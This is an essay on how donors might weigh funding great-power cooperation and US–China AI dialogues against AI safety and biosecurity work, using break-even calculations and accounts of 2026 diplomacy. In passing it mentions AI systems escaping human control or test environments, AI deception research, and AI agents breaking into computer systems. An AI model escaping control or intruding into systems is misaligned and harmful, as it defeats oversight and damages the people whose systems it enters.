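| Specific risk | Assumed size | Relative reduction per dollar that cooperation needs, as a multiple of specific work | Result if conflict is ten times harder to reduce |
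|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 points | 6 | Cooperation loses by about 60 to 1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3 points | 2 | Cooperation loses by about 20 to 1 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1 points | 0.06 | Cooperation wins by about 1.7 to 1 |

The last row shows why donors shouldn't treat "specific work" as one option. On Ord's numbers, a donor who thinks peace is a poor target because AI work is so much better should rate work on nuclear war alone even lower.

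The comparison with AI work depends mostly on the assumption that cooperation is ten times as difficult. At that difficulty, cooperation would still lose to AI work by six to one even if ending great-power war removed all of Ord's 16.7 points of existential risk. Arguing that war is a bigger risk factor than Ord thinks therefore can't close the gap, though arguing for a lower difficulty factor might. Without that assumption about war, a factor of three would have cooperation losing to AI work by about 18 to one and to pandemic work by about 6 to one.

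Besides the crowding and the disagreement among researchers described earlier, Clare points out that there are more concrete proposals for controlling dangerous pathogens than for improving relations between rivals. These are sensible reasons for choosing a number above one, but they don't justify choosing ten over three or fifty.

It is also unclear whether the figure of ten already accounts for how many people work on each problem. By the earlier, outdated counts, 13,000 people work on great-power war and 400 on AI risk, a ratio of about 33:1. If the ten measures what one more worker would achieve, it already includes this crowding, and a donor who also divided by 33 would count it twice. If it measures what doubling the workforce would achieve, the donor needs to divide by 33, and the deficit against AI risk work grows from 60:1 to about 1,900:1.

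### A field with $4 million a year

The result can reverse when the donor looks at unofficial dialogue alone. This version uses the following assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI | 10 points | Ord's judgement |
| Risk attributable to great-power war | 1.7 points | Ord's guess |
| AI safety funding | $1.8 billion a year | Forecast for 2026, rounded |
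| Effect of doubling AI safety funding | AI risk falls by a tenth | Invented |
| Philanthropy for dialogues involving the US | $4 million a year | Top of Founders Pledge's range |

On these assumptions, an extra $1.8 billion for AI safety reduces existential risk by one percentage point. By simple proportion, each $1 million lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 1 in 180,000. Spending $4 million, the cost of doubling the dialogue budget, would therefore remove about 0.0022 points, or 0.13% of the 1.7 points attributable to war. If doubling the dialogue budget cut war-related risk by 0.13%, a dollar for dialogue would do as much good as a dollar for AI safety. If it cut that risk by 1.3%, a dollar for dialogue would do ten times as much good.

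(Both doublings have to last equally long. Using logarithmic returns instead of simple proportion raises the 0.13% to about 0.19%.)

If the chance of a great-power war this century is 35%, the dialogues would have to lower it to about 34.95% to achieve a relative cut of 0.13%. The earlier example of a $2 million series of talks, with a one-in-100 chance of making war one percentage point less likely, would fall short. Two such series would cost $4 million and lower the chance of war by 0.02 percentage points in expectation, a relative cut of 0.06%. To match AI work, each series would need about a one-in-44 chance of achieving the one-point reduction. If the true chance is one in 1,000, AI work would be about 23 times as cost-effective.

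### How both answers can be right

The two calculations have the same break-even point. A 0.13% cut for $4 million is 0.033% per $1 million, while a 10% cut for $1.8 billion is 0.0056% per $1 million. The first rate is about six times the second, the same multiple needed to break even using Ord's figures.

Clare's factor of ten is about conflict as a whole, including everything governments, armies and diplomats already do to manage it. The dialogue calculation is about whether a few million dollars could still buy a useful contribution through one small channel within that problem. A donor can consistently believe that great-power conflict is extremely hard to reduce and that the next $1 million for talks is good value. Similarly, cancer as a whole could be a discouraging target for a funder even though vaccinating people against a virus that causes cancer is cheap and effective.

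The reversal combines the risk from all great-power war with the budget of a few dialogue organisations, which looks like the mismatch that *ITN 201* warns about. This is legitimate here only because the 0.13% is the effect the dialogues alone would have on the whole 1.7 points. In such cases, 80,000 Hours usually counts only the effort aimed directly at a problem, then gives the problem a lower tractability score if most progress comes from elsewhere. Governments do most of the work of preventing war, so the tractability figure for dialogues should be very low.

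Borrowing a figure from another field would be a mistake. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling all the resources devoted to a problem might reduce its damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy and by only 1% where it is slow. Doubling the budget for unofficial talks does not double all the resources, because the number of diplomats stays the same. If a donor applied even the cautious 1% figure to dialogues, the dialogues would look almost eight times as good as AI work.

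There may also be a limit to how much war-related risk talks can remove. Suppose they could remove only 2% even with unlimited money. The required 0.13% would then be about 7% of their maximum effect, which is a lot to expect from one doubling of funding. If the limit were 0.1%, they could never reach 0.13%. *ITN 201* expresses similar doubt that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI agents close to zero, so the assumption that doubling AI funding removes a tenth of the risk could also be too generous.

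AI safety has small channels too. A hypothetical neglected line of alignment research receives $4 million a year and could address 0.2 points of AI risk. If doubling its budget eliminated 5% of that risk, the extra $4 million would remove 0.01 points, over four times as much as the same money achieves in the field as a whole. Dialogues would then need to cut war-related risk by about 0.6% to match that reduction.

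### Which inputs change the answer

The table below changes one assumption at a time. In the two rows that change AI risk, war still accounts for a tenth of the total, so the amount of risk from war changes too. The last column gives the required probability that a $2 million series of talks would make war one percentage point less likely.

| Changed assumption | Cut in war-related risk needed from doubling dialogues | Chance needed for each $2 million series |
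|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 1 in 44 |
| AI risk is 2 points | 0.05% | 1 in 110 |
| AI risk is 25 points | 0.18% | 1 in 33 |
| Doubling AI funding cuts AI risk by 1% | 0.013% | 1 in 440 |
| AI funding is $3.7 billion, and doubling it still cuts the risk by a tenth | 0.06% | 1 in 90 |
| War accounts for 4.1 points | 0.05% | 1 in 105 |
| War accounts for 0.62 points | 0.36% | 1 in 16 |
| War accounts for 0.025 points | 8.9% | Impossible |

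The three figures for war are the high, middle and low results of the earlier worked example. With the low figure, even a series certain to reduce the chance of war by one percentage point would do less good than the same money spent on AI.

The size of AI risk changes the answer less than people might expect. If war always accounts for a tenth of total risk, the risk from war grows along with AI risk. The multiple that cooperation needs can then never exceed ten, because no single danger can be larger than the total.

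The tractability of AI safety matters more. If doubling the field's funding would remove only 1% of AI risk, dialogues could break even with a one-in-440 chance of success. A donor who doubts that money can buy much safety research should therefore be much more open to diplomacy, even without new evidence that diplomacy works.

The table omits the size of the dialogue budget because it doesn't affect the last column. If dialogues received $1 million a year instead of $4 million, doubling them would need to cut war-related risk by only 0.03%, but it would cost a quarter as much. A donor who can estimate the odds for one series directly doesn't need to know how much everyone else spends, except as a clue to those odds.

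The correction for backfiring applies to both sides of the comparison. If dialogue keeps 60% of its value and AI work keeps 80%, the required chance in the first row rises from one in 44 to about one in 33.

### Objections to the three factors

Wiblin (2016) points out in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework* that people can give a cause credit for the same fact three times. For example, someone might say that US–China dialogue is neglected because few people fund it, important because this neglect keeps tension high, and tractable because nobody has tried the best formats yet. All three claims rest mostly on the same observation about funding.

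Suppose that doubling the budget would solve 1% of the problem in each of two fields, one with $4 million and the other with $400 million. The next $1 million would then achieve about 100 times as much in the smaller field. A donor might count this advantage twice, rating the smaller field 100 times as tractable and also 100 times as neglected, and conclude that it is 10,000 times better. To avoid this, Wiblin suggests asking how tractable each field would be if both were equally neglected. Defining tractability as the share of the problem that doubling the budget would solve also prevents the error, provided the donor doesn't switch partway through to judging tractability by what the next dollar would achieve.

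Another solution is to drop the separate term for neglectedness. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* defines tractability as the share of a problem that an extra dollar would solve, which changes as a field grows. Existing spending then matters only for determining the field's current tractability. This shows that a ranking holds only at current funding levels, and that a crowded field can still be the best choice if its problem is large or unusually easy to reduce.

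The same post also claims that a lack of crowding can't make up for lower importance or tractability. That seems wrong, because each field has to be judged at its own level of spending. Suppose doubling the dialogue budget cut war-related risk by 0.5%. If both fields had the same budget, a dollar for AI would do more than 100 times as much good as a dollar for dialogue. But with $4 million going to dialogue and $1.8 billion to AI, a dollar for dialogue would do almost four times as much good as a dollar for AI.

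Some critics doubt that returns diminish as a field grows. *Against neglectedness* argues that the usual reasoning assumes each new person in a field is as competent as those before. If later recruits are better, a field could grow without its next dollar losing value. 80,000 Hours replies that returns probably do diminish across whole problems, and that increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation. The break-even calculations above use simple proportion, so they don't depend on whether returns diminish. But donors who treat the growth of AI funding as proof that the next grant will achieve little are assuming that they do.

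Another objection is that a field's average is a poor guide to the effect of the next grant. *Evaluation frameworks* (Dickens, 2016) states that only the true marginal impact of the donor's effort ultimately matters. The figure of 1 in 180,000 per $1 million is an average for an extra $1.8 billion spread across all of AI safety. If a donor has found an AI project five times as good as that average, each dialogue series would need a one-in-nine chance of success to compete with it. If the donor can only add to a fund that has run out of good projects, the required chance could be much lower than one in 44.

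*Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a chapter from a doctoral thesis, argues that nobody can rank promising problems without having particular solutions in mind, because the estimates have to be based on something. Someone who says "AI safety is better than peace" is saying that the best AI safety projects they know about are better than the best peace projects they know about. The chapter adds that people who reject a problem after a quick look tend not to return to it, so they may never learn that they missed its best solution. This seems a real danger for diplomacy, since some of the most useful talks are private and donors rarely see a list of them.

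### Multiplying guesses

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of three factors could be ten times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 54 in either direction. If all three are off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Some inputs are at least this uncertain. Founders Pledge cites an estimate by the researcher Martin Hellman that the chance of nuclear war is around 1% a year, with bounds of 0.1% and 10%.

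Ord's figures aren't precise enough to support a close result either. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him as writing that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". If his AI figure is three times too high and his war figure three times too low, the break-even multiple falls from six to 0.7, and cooperation needs a smaller relative reduction per dollar than AI work. If the errors go the other way, the multiple rises to 53.

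80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference, and adds the scores. As a rule of thumb, it is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by at least four points (a factor of 100), and treats a gap of three points or less (about a factor of 30) as a close call. By this standard, Clare's two-to-one result is almost no evidence about which option is better. The 20-to-one deficit against pandemic work is also a close call, and even the 60-to-one deficit against AI falls short of four points.

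Changing one input at a time can exaggerate the uncertainty, because a person's guesses about different inputs are often related. *ITN 201* recommends asking which worldviews would change several inputs together. Suppose a pessimist puts AI risk at 25 points but thinks doubling AI safety funding would remove only 2% of it, while an optimist puts the risk at 2 points and thinks doubling would remove 20%. The pessimist expects a doubling to remove 0.5 points and the optimist expects 0.4, so they value a dollar for AI safety about equally even though they disagree widely on both inputs.

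### Estimating a single grant

The three factors are most useful before a donor has a proposal to consider. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, uses them to look for outstanding opportunities. Where it can, the funder then converts benefits into a single unit and moves money between areas until the next dollar does about as much good in each. *Doing Prioritization Better* asks why people don't do this for every project, whatever its cause. One answer is that there are too many projects, and ruling out whole areas first is quicker.

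When a donor is considering a particular grant, the field's total budget is a poor guide if most of it pays for work unlike the proposal. For example, most peace aid pays for work unlike US–China talks. The donor can instead estimate the chance that the grant changes a decision, the effect of that change on existential risk, and the chance that someone else would have achieved it anyway.

The table compares the examples from earlier sections by expected reduction in existential risk per $1 million, before any correction for backfiring. The research on AI deception had no stated cost, so its figure is based on an assumed cost of $1 million.

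| Grant | Favourable assumptions | Unfavourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 11 million |
| Coefficient's biosecurity plan | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Research on AI deception | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 5.9 million |

For dialogue, the favourable case combines Ord's 1.7 points with a one-in-100 chance of making war a percentage point less likely. The unfavourable case uses 0.62 points and a one-in-1,000 chance. In the favourable column, both threat-specific grants do about seven times as much good as dialogue. But dialogue under favourable assumptions does more good than either grant under unfavourable ones, so an unusually well-connected dialogue could be a better grant than a mediocre AI or biosecurity project.

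Direct estimates also multiply guesses. 80,000 Hours warns that they are especially hard to make for political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, and for original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Dialogue resembles political advocacy, and alignment research is a kind of original research. The advantage of a direct estimate is that the donor can ask the grantee about each guess, such as who will brief the minister or which company would adopt the method.

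Doing both calculations can also reveal a bad input. If doubling the dialogue budget cut war-related risk by 1%, the figure taken from other fields, each $2 million series of talks would have about a one-in-six chance of making a great-power war one percentage point less likely this century. Few organisers would claim that much, and a donor who finds it implausible should lower the 1% estimate.

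## Funding cooperation on a single threat

The main argument for cooperation on a single threat is that diplomacy and technical work may depend on each other, though the comparison so far has treated them as competitors for the same money. A method for making AI safe does less good if a rival country won't use it, and two rivals can't rely on an agreement to use it unless each can check what the other is doing.

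### When the two kinds of work multiply

Suppose a safety method makes an AI system much less likely to escape human control but delays its release by six months. A company or government that fears losing its lead may skip the method. If everyone agrees to accept the delay, and nobody can cheat unnoticed, that fear is removed. The table gives invented levels of existential risk from AI for each combination.

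| | No agreement | Agreement between the main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable safety method | 10% | 9.5% |
| Reliable safety method | 9% | 6% |

The method alone reduces the risk by one percentage point, because only the more careful developers use it. The agreement alone reduces it by half a point by slowing the race a little. Together they reduce it by four points, 2.5 more than the sum of their separate effects.

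This doesn't mean that a donor should split a budget between the method and the agreement. If one grant makes the method 0.1 percentage points more likely and another does the same for the agreement, the chance that both grants make the difference is only one in a million, so the extra 2.5 points are worth almost nothing. The donor should care much more about how likely other people are to produce the method or the agreement.

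If the method has a 50% chance of existing and the agreement a 10% chance, making the agreement one percentage point more likely removes 0.0175 points of risk, compared with 0.0125 for the method. But if the method also has only a 10% chance, the same increase for the agreement removes just 0.0075 points, and the method becomes the better target. So although the rapid growth in AI safety funding makes another dollar for research less valuable, it could make a dollar for diplomacy more valuable, as long as the research succeeds.

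The 0.0175 points happen to be almost the same as the benefit of making great-power war one percentage point less likely in the earlier example. With these numbers, funding talks about AI is better than funding general talks if a dollar raises the chance of an AI agreement by more than it lowers the chance of war.

The benefits of technical and diplomatic work don't always multiply. Some safety methods also make AI more useful, so rivals would adopt them without an agreement. If such a method alone reduced the risk to 6.5%, the agreement would remove the same half a percentage point with or without the method. And if rivals agreed not to build the most dangerous systems at all, they would have less need for the method. The case for multiplication is strongest for methods that developers find burdensome and whose use outsiders can check.

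### Checking compliance

Compliance is harder to verify for AI and biology than for missiles. In *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world* (2025), Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution points out that many laboratories and computers have no large, distinctive physical footprint, and that negotiators failed to create a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. His suggestions include screening access to DNA synthesis tools, monitoring what leading scientists do, and using AI to spot violations, though he worries that such monitoring could violate scientists' privacy.

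The largest AI projects may be easier to find because they need a lot of hardware. If one inspection had a 20% chance of finding a hidden training run, twelve independent inspections would have a 93% chance of finding it. But if the run is in a building that no inspector knows about, the inspections aren't independent, and all twelve may miss it.

Donors have begun to fund this kind of work. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections are meant to catch security problems before a company deploys a system, including ways the system could escape its test environment. Inspectors would have to examine a competitor's system without learning its secrets, a problem similar to the one that inspectors from rival states face.

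### The case for talks about technology

In its 2021 report on great-power conflict, Founders Pledge gave three reasons for favouring research and diplomacy on emerging technology. Most of the long-term risk from great-power tension seemed to come from failed cooperation and new technologies. Funders had given nuclear issues more attention than emerging technology. Track II dialogue also looked promising but highly neglected.

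The point about nuclear funding is out of date, because AI safety now receives far more philanthropic money than nuclear risk. A donor can no longer defend the recommendation by saying that nuclear work is better funded. The recommendation may still be right, since talks between rivals about AI still receive only a tiny share of the AI safety money.

Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* is more cautious. It calls tractability the biggest concern, because states and many people within them have strong incentives to compete. It also notes that some effects of competition could reduce risk.

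In its guide to Track II, Founders Pledge argues that the subject of a dialogue matters at least as much as the meeting itself, and recommends that funders choose it as carefully as they would the topic of any other grant. On some topics, action by one country clearly isn't enough. For example, even if the US screens every DNA order, a terrorist can order from a country that doesn't.

### What donors have funded

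The table lists grants that Founders Pledge made or advised on. The first three rows come from its Track II guide and the others from its *2025 Impact Report*.

| Grant | Size | Result that Founders Pledge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings: US–China dialogue on AI | $100,000 | Shared understanding of terms such as "autonomy" |
| INHR, an organiser of unofficial talks: session on AI and biology | €115,000 | A former American official described debriefing old colleagues |
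| Pacific Forum: US–China nuclear dialogue | $200,000 | Chinese reassurances about Taiwan |
| INHR, 2025: AI, biology and advanced AI | $200,000 | None named |
| Pacific Forum, 2025: US–China–Russia dialogue, mainly nuclear | $250,000 | Launch of the dialogue |
| Center for a New American Security, 2025: AI talks in Northeast Asia | $250,000 | None named |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025: possible US–China talks on advanced AI | $140,000 | None named; the grant pays for planning |
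| Brookings and the Hoover Institution, 2025: sharing the results of AI talks | $50,000 | Roundtables and briefings for US officials |

The talks in Northeast Asia bring together experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are not rivals. The talks could still matter for an agreement with China, because companies in these places make much of the equipment needed for advanced AI. But the agenda includes export controls, which China may regard as hostile.

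Every result in the last column is an early step. A shared definition may save official negotiators time, and a briefing may reach someone who can use it, but Founders Pledge doesn't trace any of these grants to a government decision about AI or biology.

Founders Pledge makes bolder claims in its fundraising material. *Reducing global catastrophic risks* says the organisation's grants "restarted critical conversations" between the US, China and Russia. Its evidence is that money went to a new dialogue, which may show that people talked but doesn't show that the talks reduced the risk of war. Founders Pledge warns in its own guide that self-promotion makes claims about Track II hard to evaluate, and this applies to funders as well as organisers.

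Founders Pledge has also funded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and Western countries. The research group FAR.AI runs them, and their most visible product is a joint statement on AI risks from a meeting in Beijing. Such a statement can make it harder for politicians to dismiss a danger as a rival's trick, but it is weak evidence of influence on policy, since the scientists who sign are often already worried about the danger.

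Holding more dialogues won't necessarily increase their influence. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* describes Chinese AI experts being invited to several dialogues on similar topics while other important subjects get no attention. Founders Pledge therefore paid to set up the Conclave, a twice-yearly meeting in Washington where dialogue organisers, funders and American officials share information. This seems a sensible use of money, because paying for a few meetings could improve many existing dialogues.

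In 2025, Founders Pledge joined Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Carnegie to create the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Its first call drew nearly 500 applications, and it funded 12 projects, or about one in 40, for a total of $5.44 million and an average of about $450,000 each. The low success rate may mean good projects are short of money, although some of the rejected ones were presumably weak.

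The Astralis Foundation, whose priorities include cooperation with China, works on a much larger scale. In its first 18 months, it raised and spent more than $30 million, funding more than 15 grantees. Manifund's list of grantees includes the Singapore AI Safety Hub but gives no grant sizes. If even 5% of the $100 million Astralis hopes to give in 2026 went to dialogue with China, that would exceed the top of Founders Pledge's estimate for all philanthropic funding of dialogues involving the US. A donor should ask Astralis how much goes to such dialogue before assuming that the field is still neglected.

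### What governments agreed in 2026

The first government dialogue on AI between the US and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, had modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. China seems to have seen the dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, whereas the US treated it as risk management.

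More than two years passed without another official meeting on AI. In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold a new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

Later in September, after Xi visited the White House, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", so there is little doubt about what the governments promised.

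The United States and China promised fairly little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said the countries would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. In mid-November, it was still publicly unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

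What the leaders agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November is less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails". According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Bessent went further and announced an agreement on military AI, but that no written statement after the talks mentioned it.

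Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second version, a general could approve a campaign and leave the choice of every target to a machine. Until the governments publish a text, a donor should give this agreement little weight.

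A wider declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, had appeared ten days earlier. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Signatures from leading American developers have some value, but a declaration without the US or Chinese government does little to restrain the rivalry between the two countries.

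These agreements are all closer to the Cold War hotline than to the agreement in the two-by-two table, which would make both rivals use a costly safety method. A channel for incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding while leaving the race to build AI almost unchanged.

### Goodwill or shared fear

These agreements are a reason to fund better relations of every kind if they came from general goodwill. But if fear of AI led to them, a donor might achieve more by helping both governments understand the danger.

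There is some evidence that general goodwill helps countries cooperate on a single threat. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and they were discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country. Without a general improvement in relations, they might not have met to talk about AI.

The US and China cooperated on AI incidents while still competing hard over the technology. Disputes over trade and Taiwan continued in September, and Trump resisted limits on AI while Xi asked for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres.

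Fear probably shaped what the United States and China discussed. AI agents broke into real computer systems over the summer, and The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes how these incidents reached the agenda for the September summit. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that either country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), an American participant in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua said it rested on "mutual interest", not "mutual trust".

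Trump and Xi agreed in May to start talking, so the summer's incidents can't have caused that agreement. Most plausibly, better relations brought the leaders together and fear gave them something specific to agree on. If so, technical research may help negotiators as well as engineers by producing tests that convince both governments a danger is real, though such tests could also frighten each side into racing faster.

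Unofficial talks may have helped too. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had been running for seven years, so it kept experts in contact through the long gap in official talks. But a summit has many causes, and officials might well have reached the same limited agreement without the dialogue, so it seems fair to give it only a small share of the credit.

### Whether rivalry has to ease first

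O'Hanlon argues that the focus on war between great powers "is obscuring other existential threats", above all the misuse of AI and modern biology. American strategists spend much of their time on China and Russia, so they may neglect the risk that a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen. On this view, a donor who funds another general discussion of Taiwan adds to an already crowded debate.

However, O'Hanlon also gives the main reply to this argument. Territorial disputes give the great powers reasons to use AI against each other, and he thinks this prevents them from truly cooperating on AI safety. He therefore bases his programme on settling or easing these disputes. If he is right, talks on a single threat will achieve little while Taiwan remains a possible cause of war, and funding for general cooperation should come first.

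History supports only a weaker version of this claim. O'Hanlon himself says that the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests and set up hotlines during the worst years of the Cold War. In 2026, the US and China likewise agreed to the incident channel without either first giving way on Taiwan. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Xiao isn't neutral, because he helps to run the Tsinghua centre that holds the dialogue with Brookings, but the record so far supports this view.

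Rivalry seems to limit how deeply countries cooperate more than whether they cooperate at all. Countries that distrust each other can still agree to report accidents, since neither gives up much. They will find it far harder to accept inspectors or delay a powerful AI system. A donor who hopes for agreements like accident reporting can fund talks about AI now. A donor who thinks only stricter agreements like inspections or delays would reduce existential risk has more reason to also fund work on general relations, or verification research that lets an agreement depend less on trust.

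### Cooperation that can pay off soon

If dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, a donor can't count on having the 15 years that Pugwash had before the treaty on missile defence.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI arrives within three years, a 30% chance that it arrives in the seven years after that, and a 40% chance that it takes longer. A project that needs ten years to produce results can help in at most 40% of cases, while one that needs three years can help in up to 70%. To match the faster project's expected benefit, the slower one has to do 1.75 times as much good when it finishes in time.

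The need for quick results favours existing dialogues over new ones. Founders Pledge notes that participants may spend the early meetings of a dialogue exchanging information before they can work on solutions. A group that has met for years can send a specific proposal to officials much sooner. Training mid-career arms control experts to understand AI, which Founders Pledge supported with a $100,000 grant in 2025, is likely to take longer to affect policy.

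Drafting rules for the new incident channel is an unusually specific short-term project. The rules would set which events deserve an alert, who receives it and how quickly the other side should answer. The threshold for an alert needs to be low enough to include serious accidents without overwhelming officials with trivial reports. Former officials and engineers from both countries could draft the rules and test them in exercises, but their governments would also need people who can act on them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that approval from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

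Invented odds can illustrate what such a project might be worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident that one country could mistake for an attack, and that a working channel reduces the chance of war after such an incident from 2% to 1%. The channel then makes war 0.2 percentage points less likely. Based on the earlier worked example, this lowers existential risk by about 1 in 28,000. If a $300,000 grant has a 1% chance of making the channel work when it otherwise wouldn't, the grant lowers existential risk by about 1 in 2.8 million, or 1 in 840,000 per $1 million.

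That result falls between the earlier favourable and unfavourable estimates for a general US–China dialogue, and it leaves out any benefit from containing the AI accident itself. The 1% is the weakest input because official talks are already under way, and governments may do this work without a donor or may ignore outside advice.

The timing of verification work is harder to judge. Inspections that both countries trust could take many years to develop, so a donor who expects dangerous AI soon might decide not to fund the work. But if a frightening accident suddenly made both governments want an agreement, a month would be too short to develop the inspections. Even a modest chance of such an accident is a reason to start funding early. The Pugwash scientists, for example, had worked out an idea for sealed seismic detectors before negotiators found it useful.

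How quickly a fund spends its money also matters. Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund granted about $1.7 million in 2025 and had about $7.5 million available that December, enough for more than four years at that rate. The fund planned to spend most of this money in the following quarters. A donor who wants quick results could ask whether it did, or give directly to a dialogue that has a date set for its next session.

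## Dividing a budget when the estimates are weak

A donor who has compared the options must divide a fixed sum of money using estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Donors have less reason than investors to give a little to everything, as many people would. One bad bet could ruin an investor, but Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* points out that philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt, so donors can take bigger risks for a larger expected benefit.

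### Why uncertainty alone doesn't justify spreading

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that in simple cases a donor does the most expected good by giving to one charity, and should reject risk aversion when other people's welfare is at stake. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an AI grant is better than a dialogue, and that the whole budget would do two units of good if spent on the better option and one unit if spent on the worse. Giving everything to the AI grant has an expected value of 1.6 units, while splitting the money equally has an expected value of 1.5. The split ensures that half the money goes to the better option, but it does about 6% less expected good.

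The world should support a variety of projects, but Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* concludes that each donor should give to whichever charity is most underfunded. If a donor thinks dialogues should get 1% as much philanthropic money as AI safety, dialogues should get about $18.5 million a year. Dialogues involving the US get at most $4 million, so a donor with $100,000 should give all of it to dialogues rather than 1% of it. If the right share were 0.01%, or $185,000 a year, dialogues would already have too much and all the donor's money should go to AI safety.

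Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation, objects that donors need extreme confidence in their moral judgements and in the effects of their giving to concentrate on one cause. That requirement seems too strong for a small donor whose doubts are mostly about facts, since 60% confidence was enough in the example above. The objection is more convincing for large budgets, where the best projects run out.

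### Falling returns and learning

Suppose the first extra dollar for a small field does *k* times as much good as a dollar for a large one. If returns are logarithmic, and the gift is too small to affect returns in the large field, the donor should give the small field:

Amount for the small field = *S* × (*k* − 1)

*S* is the small field's existing annual spending. If dialogues receive $4 million a year and start out twice as good as AI safety, the first $4 million of the donor's annual giving should go to dialogues and the rest to AI safety. A donor with $100,000 would have money left for AI safety only if dialogues started out less than 2.5% better. The blog The Ethical Economist argues more generally that most donors give too little to fill a charity's budget, so they should resist the urge to diversify.

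Grantees may also be unable to use the money. A dozen retired officials can't attend three times as many meetings just because a donor triples the budget. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* describes a useful precaution. When Rethink Priorities recommends a grant several times a fund's current budget, it holds some money back until it sees what opportunities arise.

Learning is another reason to divide a budget. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* notes that active donors to several charities may find it easier to get information about each. Suppose a $500,000 dialogue has a 20% chance of being three times as good per dollar as the best AI grant, and an 80% chance of being only a fifth as good. On average, it does 76% as much good per dollar as the AI grant, so a donor who will have no more money to give should choose the AI grant.

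A donor who could later move $3 million to a successful dialogue should fund the trial. It costs the equivalent of $120,000 of AI work, but the 20% chance of finding a much better use for $3 million is worth $1.2 million. The real benefit is smaller, because that figure assumes the trial would fully reveal how good the dialogue is, and in practice it would do so only partly.

Small grants have sometimes led to important programmes. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, many of its most important AI safety grantees didn't look important at first, and one of them started with a $250,000 grant. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often small grants fail.

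### How the donor's size matters

A donor with $100,000 could pay for one inexpensive dialogue session or buy 2,500 to 5,000 respirators. Careful research on all the options could use up much of the gift's value, so it is usually better to choose one project the donor knows well or one specialist fund. Longview Philanthropy has closed its Emerging Challenges Fund, which let any donor support work on AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors. Founders Pledge still runs a fund that covers all three risks and relations between great powers.

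Small donors can also act faster than large ones. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that they should give before an expected large influx of philanthropic money, and start projects that the largest funders won't. This is good advice for AI safety if the money arrives, since the same projects may have many other funders in 2028.

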